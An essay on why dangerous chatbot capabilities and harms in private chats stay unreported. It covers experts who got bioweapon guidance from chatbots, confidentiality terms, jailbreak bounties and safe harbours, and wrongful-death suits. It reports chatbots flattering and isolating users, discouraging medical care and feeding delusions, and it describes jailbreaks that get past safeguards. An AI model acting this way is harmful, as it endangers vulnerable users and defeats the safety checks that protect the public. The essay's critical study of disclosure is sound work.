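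In the summer of 2025, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, was testing an unreleased chatbot for an AI company when it told him how to make a notorious pathogen resistant to treatment and how to release it to kill as many people as possible. He asked the newspaper that reported the test not to name the pathogen, for fear of inspiring an attack. He also refused to name the chatbot, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but Relman thought them insufficient. Readers can't judge whether he is right because they don't know which chatbot he tested.

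Relman's test took place before release, but Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got similar answers from chatbots that anyone can use. He shared conversations in which ChatGPT discussed spreading biological material over a city, Google's Gemini ranked livestock diseases by the damage they could do, and Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin. He considered others too dangerous to share. A scientist in the American Midwest asked a Google research tool how to make a virus that once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words of instructions. He let the newspaper describe the answer but not name him, because he feared professional reprisal.

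### Fear of helping an attacker

Relman and Esvelt were worried about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined this as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because potential spread counts, a transcript that Esvelt keeps to himself is already a hazard if it might leak. The definition excludes false information, so a recipe that doesn't work is not an information hazard, although the person who receives it may be unable to tell that it doesn't work.

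A post can be dangerous even if it leaves out the details. Bostrom calls specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, a data hazard. A general idea is an idea hazard if a skilled person can work out the rest from it. Drawing attention to a dangerous possibility that is already public knowledge creates an attention hazard, because attackers have many methods to choose from and an expert's warning helps them narrow the search. This explains why Relman withheld even the name of the pathogen.

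Responsible people who find a dangerous capability all have the same reason to keep quiet, which is that they fear helping an attacker, so having more users may not lead to many more public reports. But responsible people sometimes disagree about what to do. Esvelt and others worried that news articles could guide attackers, but they also hoped that publicity would lead to better safeguards. Esvelt thought companies cannot fix a weakness unless an expert has told them about it.

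Someone who finds a dangerous capability can also warn officials privately. In 2023 Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and it gave accurate instructions. He put the unassembled parts in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting on biological risks.

### Contracts, terms of service and careers

Confidentiality agreements affect the people best able to recognise a dangerous answer, because companies hire experts like Relman to look for such answers. Outsiders who test a chatbot on their own have usually signed no such agreement, but to get an account they must accept the company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts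 without warning or a chance to appeal. Some researchers feared that they would lose access or be sued if they published their findings.

Longpre and colleagues also reported informal discussions with people who test AI systems. Some researchers shared their findings only with close contacts, and delays were most common with the most sensitive results. Others had an incentive to study milder attacks because they were unsure how companies would react to more dangerous ones. If nobody tests a dangerous attack for this reason, there is no finding to withhold. These are the impressions of researchers who were campaigning for better protection, and they do not show how often any of this happened.

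A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test its system in good faith and follow agreed rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection of this kind. Their policies did not even allow researchers to jailbreak a chatbot to find out whether it threatened US national security.

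Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software have had more protection since 2022, when the US Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute them for good-faith work. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief policy officer, as saying that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, therefore introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support the researcher if someone else does.

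Some restrictions only delay publication. In a disclosure policy quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic tells researchers to notify it before revealing a vulnerability and asks to coordinate the timing, but supports their right to publish eventually. A safe harbour would do little, however, for a scientist who fears an employer or colleagues more than an AI company.

### Payment for private reports

Companies also pay people to report dangerous findings privately. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary biology bounty into an ongoing private programme. Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company doubled the reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, here meaning one that defeats the safeguards across a set of biology questions chosen by OpenAI. Partial successes may earn smaller rewards.

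OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of the earlier version, in which the agreement covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications. Under such terms, participants cannot tell the public whether the safeguards failed or how thoroughly they held up.

Minor discoveries are less likely to earn money. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, a separate programme, excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would easily find. People lose no reward by posting these, but someone who posts a serious biological jailbreak may give up $50,000. The failures that people post are therefore likely to be less serious than those they find. But the bounty does not necessarily reduce what the public learns, because some of the people who report to the developer would never have posted their findings anyway.

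A company can keep a method secret and still publish the result of a test. HackerOne reports that 339 researchers took part in Anthropic's jailbreak challenge of February 2025 and held over 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks. Anyone can learn from this that outsiders got past the safeguards, without learning how they did it. (Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system that it had not yet released, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.)

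A private report can also leave other companies exposed to the same flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that many jailbreaks and other flaws work on more than one company's models. A tester who has promised OpenAI to keep a finding secret may be unable to warn Google about it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper, says that many researchers tell only one developer about a flaw or do not report it at all, but it does not estimate how many.

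The paper recommends that companies accept reports about a wide range of flaws and protect the people who send them. Each report would follow a standard form and explain how to reproduce the flaw and, where possible, how often it occurs. A new coordination centre would then pass the report to every affected company, to government agencies where appropriate and, after a delay, to the public. The centre would set the delay for sensitive flaws, and companies could ask for more time to make repairs. The finder would no longer have to choose between telling one company and telling everyone, though the information hazard would remain.

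### Users who hide a dangerous answer or fail to recognise it

A malicious user who gets useful help from a chatbot has reason to keep it secret, because the developer might block the answer and the police might investigate. Police in Gujarat, India, arrested a physician whom they accused of trying to make a poison for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. He had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search, according to a lead investigator cited by The New York Times. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information he looked for was already available online. The case may therefore not involve a dangerous capability, but it shows that the public may learn of such use only after an arrest.

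Most other users could not recognise a dangerous answer if they received one. The scientist who obtained the 8,000 words about a virus judged that the text contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. Few people know enough virology to make that judgement. An untrained user might be alarmed by harmless nonsense or overlook a protocol that would work.

The few people who can recognise a dangerous answer are likely to be specialists. They are also the people most likely to work under contract for AI companies, to have a career in the field at risk and to worry about misuse, all of which are reasons not to publish. Ordinary users' willingness to post alarming answers is therefore weak evidence that a dangerous one will become public.

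### Whether the answers were dangerous

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the newspaper that the conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google said its biologists had found that Esvelt's chats with an earlier version of Gemini contained only public, harmless information. It added that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, including the one about the pandemic virus. Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act.

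The New York Times showed the conversations to seven experts. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the suggested strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the practical advice could help skilled biologists refine their plans. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus, which he compared to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. But he too was concerned about experienced people using AI.

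Research gives some support to both views, since a model can answer hard questions correctly without enabling a beginner to do the work. In one study that the newspaper describes, ChatGPT did better than 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory procedures. Other work, including a study backed by AI companies, found that chatbots can teach beginners certain laboratory skills but don't help much with the full range of tasks needed to make a virus from scratch.

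Settling the dispute would require measuring how much more a person can do with the chatbot than without it. Anthropic uses this comparison in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak that led a model to find a famous software flaw would have rated as severe before any other tool could find it, but would rate zero today because every scanner now detects that flaw. In biology, a direct test would require people to try to make a weapon with and without help, which nobody could responsibly organise. Researchers can use harmless tasks instead, but they have to argue that the results carry over to weapons.

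Outsiders also lack the most important evidence. Esvelt withheld the chats he considered most dangerous, so the companies' assurances cover only the less dangerous ones, and he cannot publish the rest to prove his point. Relman's chatbot has no named maker who could reply. Google may be right that everything Gemini told Esvelt was already public, but that may not make it harmless. A model that ranks known threats by the damage they would cause does part of an attacker's work by pointing out the worst ones, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

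### The cryptography findings of December 2026

AI companies face the same choice when their own staff find something dangerous. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The public could not have used those models to find the weaknesses. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

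Earlier that year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two other attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

Outsiders could check at least some of that work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone given the code for the attack on HAWK could run it against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The attack on AES was harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof might need an expert to confirm that it proved the right statement.

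Outsiders had to rely on officials for information about the December findings. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but declined to identify the algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

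There is a good argument for this secrecy. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so systems must move to different algorithms, and the two companies don't expect to finish moving their own until the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods now would help attackers long before everyone had switched. The companies also say that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

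The partial disclosure also had drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly conflicting warnings in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin plunged and the shares of cybersecurity companies soared. Bostrom warned that concealment can make an idea more attractive, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. Showing that something is possible can also encourage others to try it. The announcement therefore carried some risk even though it left out the methods, but saying nothing would have given other organisations less reason to hurry.

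### Posted jailbreaks and justified secrecy

Some people publish ways of getting past safeguards despite the threat of a ban or a lawsuit. Screenshots of jailbreaks were among the first things ChatGPT users shared in 2022, and Longpre and colleagues cite about 20 research papers on weaknesses in released models. One person who thinks publication is harmless, or who enjoys the attention, can make a method public even if everyone else who found it keeps quiet.

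However, a posted jailbreak usually shows only that a model can be made to answer questions its developer wanted it to refuse, which the poster can demonstrate with a mild example. Finding out how much information the model can provide about pathogens, and whether its answers would work, requires asking the dangerous questions and having an expert check the replies. Relman and Esvelt held back the results of such tests. The public may therefore know a good deal about how weak the safeguards are but very little about the capabilities they are meant to restrict.

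People who find a dangerous capability may also be right to keep it secret. The argument for openness comes from software security. Anthropic notes that security researchers have long considered responsible disclosure a net benefit, because a report helps defenders, who learn what to fix, more than it helps attackers. This depends on someone being able to fix the problem. A developer can train a model to refuse a question about a pathogen, but it can't take back an answer that people have already copied. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that biology worried him most, partly because it is so difficult to defend against.

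Telling only the developer may therefore be better than telling everyone, at least until the developer has dealt with the problem. But if nobody else learns of the problem, outsiders cannot judge the fix. Relman's complaint that the new safeguards were insufficient puts no pressure on the company, because he cannot name the company. Revealing that the flaw exists after a delay, without publishing the dangerous answers, would avoid much of this difficulty. This would not work in cases where simply revealing that the flaw exists would be dangerous.

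### Measuring what goes unreported

Nobody knows what share of dangerous discoveries stays private. Companies that run bounties could publish how many valid reports they receive, how serious each one is and how long repairs take. HackerOne's figures for the Anthropic challenge show that companies can publish such totals without revealing the methods used. A body that received confidential reports from several companies could count how many of the reported flaws had also become public.

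It could also estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose two teams search the same model separately. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total, and the two teams together have found 58. If five of those 58 have been made public, that is about 9% of the known flaws. Teams that use similar techniques will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimated total too low.

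An anonymous survey of testers could show how many findings they had withheld and why. The best remedy depends on the reason. If testers mainly fear lawsuits and bans, reports should increase more at companies that adopt HackerOne's safe harbour than at similar companies that do not. If they mainly fear helping an attacker, legal protection will change little, and a confidential coordination centre would be more useful. Malicious users would not answer the survey truthfully or send reports to the centre. A law requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities would reveal only those the companies themselves had noticed.

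## Whether harm in private conversations comes to light without a lawsuit

Relman and Esvelt understood what the chatbots had told them and could choose how much to publish, but a person harmed by a chatbot in a private conversation may not realise that anything has gone wrong. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy and consulted ChatGPT as she gave up the medicine that controlled most of her seizures. The New York Times went through more than 270,000 messages between her and the chatbot. Colliander (2026) writes in *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, a Swedish report on the case, that the newspaper counted at least 158 occasions on which she expressed worry. ChatGPT attributed her confusion to her brain readjusting, and once told her that she had absolutely no reason to be concerned. In her last message, on 11 February 2026, she asked about a pain in her head. The chatbot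 replied that it was not dangerous, and she died within three days.

Wan noticed her symptoms but took them to the chatbot. Her parents allege that it had advised her not to mention her plan to a doctor, and that it praised her for declining a blood test that would have shown how little medicine was in her system. If that is accurate, her conversations with the chatbot harmed her and also kept her from the doctors best placed to recognise the harm.

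### Why people in distress seldom post

Other families make similar allegations. In Ticong (2026), *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*, the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, say he asked ChatGPT questions about drugs that he was afraid to ask elsewhere. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, says that before his suicide, GPT-4o discouraged him from confiding in his family. Scott Winters, a former pastor who survived blood clots in both lungs, alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) that ChatGPT isolated him from relatives who were urging him to get medical care.

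These people are suing for damages, and their lawyers have reason to stress isolation because it helps explain why nobody stepped in. But users who aren't isolated also have reasons to keep quiet. Someone who trusts the chatbot doesn't see that anything went wrong, and someone who has begun to doubt it would have to make their own drug use, illness or thoughts of suicide public to show what it said. Trust and shame are likely to affect most people a chatbot harms in this way, so having more users may lead to few additional reports.

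Relatives often learn of the conversations only after the harm has occurred. Adam Raine's parents searched his phone for an explanation of his death, expecting to find it in text messages or social media, but found months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death*. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, knew that he used the chatbot for schoolwork and had never worried about it. After his suicide in April 2026, Lebanese police examined his devices, and the family went three months without information, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

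### From harm to a court filing

The first prominent suit of this kind was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google on 22 October, nearly eight months later. According to Fortune (2025), she alleges that the bot told him to "come home" after he had expressed suicidal thoughts and never directed him to a helpline.

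Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI 137 days later, on 26 August. Wan's parents took longer, filing suit on 27 October 2026. The table compares these with three more recent cases. The count starts from the last reported message for Wan and Habib, and from the day the school intervened for Emma, a 13-year-old who survived.

| Case | Death or crisis | Suit filed | Days between |
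|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | 28 February 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 237 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 137 |
| Nelson's parents v. OpenAI | 31 May 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 346 |
| Wan v. OpenAI | 11 February 2026 | 27 October 2026 | 258 |
| Emma Doe v. Google | 17 March 2026 | 2 November 2026 | 230 |
| Habib v. OpenAI | 22 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 175 |

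By comparison, OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o about five days after starting to release it. The harm stayed hidden for longer than the delays in the table, because the conversations had usually been going on for months before the death or crisis.

A company may have withdrawn a model by the time a family sues over it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after Wan died, more than eight months before her parents sued. The company called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" but said that it involved an older version and that newer models are better at recognising emergencies. It gave a similar answer about Nelson, according to Moneywise. The newer models may well be safer, but a suit over a withdrawn model comes too late to warn the people who were using it, and outsiders can no longer test that model in ChatGPT.

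### The lawsuits by the end of 2026

Early in 2026 a California judge brought a group of suits against OpenAI together in San Francisco so that one court could handle their shared questions. The group had 13 suits according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and 12 according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that in July lawyers for the families told the court to expect 50 or more, in litigation that could take years. By 1 December the group had grown to 33, according to Focal News.

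*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen new complaints filed on 13 and 14 October, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. Besides Habib's father, the private plaintiffs included Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who both say that months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Tech Justice Law (2026), a nonprofit that represents them, says they are now recovering.

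The states accuse OpenAI mainly of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, and California followed in November, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A state can sue without a bereaved family coming forward, so these cases could expose harms that no private plaintiff has raised. But the examples of suicide, delusions and dangerous medical advice in the October complaints closely resemble those in the private suits.

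Some of the conversations came to light because of violence against other people. In April 2026, families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits over a school shooting. According to Michigan Public (2026), they allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to tell the authorities. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes an earlier case, in which the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman alleged that ChatGPT had intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself.

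Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) sets out the allegations in the Google case. Emma reached Gemini through a search page on the laptop her North Carolina school had given her, and by March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The chatbot allegedly convinced her that she had serious psychological disorders and taught her to hide her distress from family and friends. On 17 March the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral", which she had begun 32 days earlier, and school staff and her parents intervened in time. The complaint alleges that "At no time did Google's products issue an alert of any kind." No court has ruled on the allegations. The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) calls the case the first known of its kind over AI built into Chromebooks.

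Emma's case is a clear example of private harm that someone else discovered in time to help. But they discovered it because software flagged her document, which might not have happened if she had kept her plans within the chat or written them on a computer the school didn't monitor.

Courts have so far ruled mostly on whether suits can go ahead. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* notes that a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in May 2025. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as free speech, and Google said that it had not designed or run the app. In San Francisco, a central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt the company from the stricter rules on defective products.

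OpenAI also disputes that it caused the harm. In its formal answer to the Raine suit in November 2025, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had got around ChatGPT's safeguards in breach of OpenAI's terms. In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, it says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

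### What a case must get through

The harm usually has to be severe before a lawyer will take the case. Lawyers in such suits commonly work for a share of the damages, so a death or a long hospital stay can justify the cost. Survivors also sue, and three of the seven suits that families and users filed against OpenAI on 6 November 2025 concerned people who were still alive. One of them, Allan Brooks of Ontario, alleges in a complaint quoted by Fortune (2025) that ChatGPT had been a useful tool for more than two years before it drew him into delusions that cost him money and damaged his reputation. Someone who believed in a false discovery for a few weeks and then dropped it has much less to sue over.

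The conversations also have to still exist and be accessible, but a user can delete a chat, and relatives may be unable to unlock a phone. Without the logs, Wan's death would probably have looked like the result of a known risk of her illness. The King County medical examiner attributed it to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to her family's lawyers.

Then the family has to be willing to make at least part of the logs public, including anything the person said about them. Some parents will prefer to protect their child's privacy. People who live alone may have nobody to check their logs. A survivor who still believes what the chatbot said will see no reason to complain.

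Whether people find a lawyer depends partly on which lawyers are looking for clients. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI before filing four more in October. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page about the Chromebook case, invites parents to fill in a form if their children were harmed through a school computer. An increase in suits may therefore reflect more advertising by lawyers as well as more harm.

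The plaintiff also needs a court that can hear the case. Some foreign families have found one. Wan's parents sued over the death of a Chinese citizen, and a Canadian mother filed in California in June 2026. But Habib's father first had to reach lawyers in the United States, and Focal News says his was the first case from the Middle East in the San Francisco group. ChatGPT has users worldwide, and few of their families are likely to know that they could sue in California.

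Together these hurdles favour cases in which a young or previously healthy person died, left detailed records and had devoted relatives. They hide milder harms, harms to people without close family, and gradual deterioration that relatives put down to an existing illness. The last group may be large, since a chatbot could plausibly do most damage to people who were already unwell. (At least one such person has sued. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a survivor with bipolar disorder who filed in July 2026.)

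### What courts disclose and what stays closed

A complaint usually becomes public when it is filed and often quotes the chat logs at length, though the plaintiff's lawyers choose the passages. OpenAI said the excerpts in the Raine complaint needed more context, but it gave the court the fuller transcripts under seal, so the public could not compare the two.

If the case continues, it enters discovery, in which both sides must hand over relevant documents and their staff may have to testify under oath. This can reveal what a company knew, which public testing cannot show. Richard Seeborg, a federal judge, refused to halt one wrongful-death suit while the San Francisco cases proceed. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, and that the risk of harm to others may differ from the risk of self-harm.

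The companies may have known a good deal about these conversations. Fortune's article on the Raine suit mentions an allegation that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes new suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which allege that officials in charge of public relations overruled the safety team's recommendation to report the shooter's account. OpenAI disputes these claims about its internal decisions. Sworn testimony could help settle the dispute, but judges often let companies keep internal documents confidential unless they become trial evidence.

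Many cases never reach a trial. In January 2026, ten months before Garcia's trial date, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. They did not disclose the terms. The complaint and the early rulings remain public, but a jury will not decide whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death, and documents the companies handed over may never become public.

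Arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case, can keep even the complaint from becoming public. OpenAI's terms send most disputes with American users to arbitration. One mother told a US Senate committee in September 2025 that Character Technologies had tried to force her into arbitration because her son had accepted the app's terms at 15. Bereaved relatives suing over their own loss may be able to argue that they never agreed to any terms, but an adult who used the chatbot and survived did agree to them. Arbitration may therefore hide a larger share of the harms people survive than of the deaths.

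### What people had reported before the suits

Harm in private conversations can become public without a lawsuit. Wikipedia lists several press reports from 30 March 2023 about a married man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. His widow told the story a year and a half before Garcia sued.

In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no cases at the time and offered the idea as a hypothesis.

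The cases became widely known in the spring of 2025. A Reddit thread about "ChatGPT-induced psychosis" drew replies from people whose partners believed the chatbot had revealed cosmic truths to them. *Rolling Stone* interviewed some of these people for an article published on 4 May, and The New York Times published its own investigation in June. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian whose relative had needed hospital treatment, founded the Human Line Project, a support group that collects such accounts. That August, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, wrote on social media that he had seen 12 people in hospital that year after they lost touch with reality because of AI. By the time the Raines sued, delusions linked to chatbots were familiar enough that Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit* described them as a phenomenon of recent months.

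The seven suits of 6 November 2025 came six months after the *Rolling Stone* article. Brooks gave his transcripts to The New York Times, which published an analysis of them in August, three months before he sued. He had escaped his delusion by asking a different chatbot, Gemini, about his supposed mathematical discovery, and it told him that the discovery was very unlikely to be real. He could then recognise the failure and explain it to a reporter, which Adam Raine and Bowen Wan could not do.

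Delusions may be easier to discover than other private harms because other people tend to notice them. A person who believes they have a cosmic mission often tells their family, and the family may then look for others in the same position. Relatives have much less to notice when someone is hiding thoughts of suicide.

Some deaths became public without a lawsuit. In August 2025 the journalist Laura Reiley published an essay in The New York Times about her daughter Sophie, who had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" for months before her suicide. The family discovered the conversations five months after she died. The news site SFGate told Sam Nelson's story in January 2026, four months before his parents sued.

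More often, though, press coverage and a lawsuit come at about the same time. The New York Times published its articles on Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and Bowen Wan on the day of the suit or the day after. Newspapers like to have a legal document to quote, and families who have decided to sue are usually ready to share the logs. The Express Tribune's *Families sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT drove users to suicide* (2025) reports that CNN read about 70 pages of the last conversation between ChatGPT and Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died in July 2025. CNN's story also appeared as his parents sued. Suicides, then, often become public through a lawsuit, but they can become public without one.

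Many of the people in the earlier reports were anonymous, and a Reddit post about someone's husband is hard to check. Sakata's 12 patients came from one doctor's practice, and he couldn't tell how many would have become ill anyway. Still, the reports were enough to show that the problem deserved investigation.

### Why lawsuits cannot give a rate of harm

Nobody knows what proportion of serious cases gets past each hurdle, and the number of suits depends heavily on it. If half of all serious cases passed each of five hurdles, independently of one another, one case in 32 would end in a suit, and the 33 suits in San Francisco would imply about 1,100 serious cases. If only a third passed each hurdle, one case in 243 would end in a suit, and the same 33 suits would imply about 8,000.

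The true figure could also be below 33, because a suit doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm. According to the World Health Organization, more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 45,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would have died by suicide within a year, even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would have written to it about their despair. Lawyers could therefore find distressing conversations even if ChatGPT had prevented more suicides than it contributed to.

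To estimate the effect of chatbot use, researchers would have to compare people who came to harm with people who did not. They could take patients admitted to hospital with a first episode of psychosis, find similar people who had not become ill, and ask both groups for their chat records. If 60 of 200 patients and 40 of 200 others had used a chatbot heavily, the odds of heavy use would be 60 ÷ 140 among the patients and 40 ÷ 160 among the others, a ratio of about 1.7. The researchers would still have to check whether the heavy use began before the illness, because people who are becoming ill may start talking to a chatbot more. To turn the ratio into a rate, they would also need the total number of such admissions in the area and the share of the population that uses chatbots heavily.

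OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in February 2026 offers another test. If that model was unusually harmful, admissions for psychosis might have fallen slightly afterwards, with a larger fall among its heaviest users. A small effect would be hard to detect because psychosis has many other causes. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of distress, but a user can be distressed during a conversation without being harmed by it.

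Coroners and medical examiners could request the chat records in a random sample of suicides, overdoses and unexplained deaths, including those in which nobody suspects a chatbot. The sample would include people without devoted relatives or a lawyer, and it might identify a death like Wan's, which the official cause alone would never connect to ChatGPT.

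## Whether users can notice effects that build up slowly

If a person's friendships or skills change slightly over a year of daily chatbot use, the person may not notice. There is also no single event to investigate, as there is when a coroner asks for chat records after a death.

Suppose a student gets a chatbot's help with every essay, and after a year she finds it hard to plan one alone. No single session made much difference. She also changed courses and took a part-time job, either of which might explain the difficulty. She can't know how well she would plan by now if she had never used the chatbot, even from her complete chat history, because it would show only the help she received.

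Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 partly because the model changed abruptly, and they could compare it with the version they had used the week before. If the same change had taken two years, fewer people would probably have commented on it.

Researchers avoid this problem with randomised trials. They assign people by chance to use the chatbot or not, so that other causes affect both groups about equally, and then compare the groups' averages.

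### How many people a trial needs

Researchers often give the size of an effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If a chatbot raises loneliness by d = 0.1, a person who would have been at the 50th percentile moves to about the 54th, a change few people could detect in themselves.

A gradual effect too small for users to notice could still matter across a large population. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and 5% of people are lonely enough to need help. If everyone becomes lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations, that share rises to about 6.1%. Among 500 million users, more than 5 million additional people would need help.

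To detect an effect of d standard deviations, a trial needs roughly 16/d² people in each of two groups. With n people per group, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two averages by about √(2/n) standard deviations, which is called the standard error. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires d to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² ÷ d², or about 16/d².

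| Effect (d) | People per group | Where the middle person ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 66th percentile |
| 0.2 | 400 | 58th percentile |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 54th percentile |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 52nd percentile |

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) planned for 380 people per group, about twice what the rule suggests, to detect an effect of 0.30. They needed more people because they wanted at least a 90% chance of detecting it and adjusted for testing several outcomes at once.

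Measuring everyone at the start reduces the number of people a study needs. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variation between people, so the study needs about 580 people instead of 1,600. This works well over a month, but the correlation is likely to weaken over several years, making the reduction smaller in longer studies.

### Loneliness and emotional dependence

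*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran to study emotional use. In the trial, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type or to speak with one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything at all.

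People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they spent less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so a lonely month may have led them to chat more. The conditions the researchers assigned had small, mixed effects. Compared with open-ended conversation, for example, personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot.

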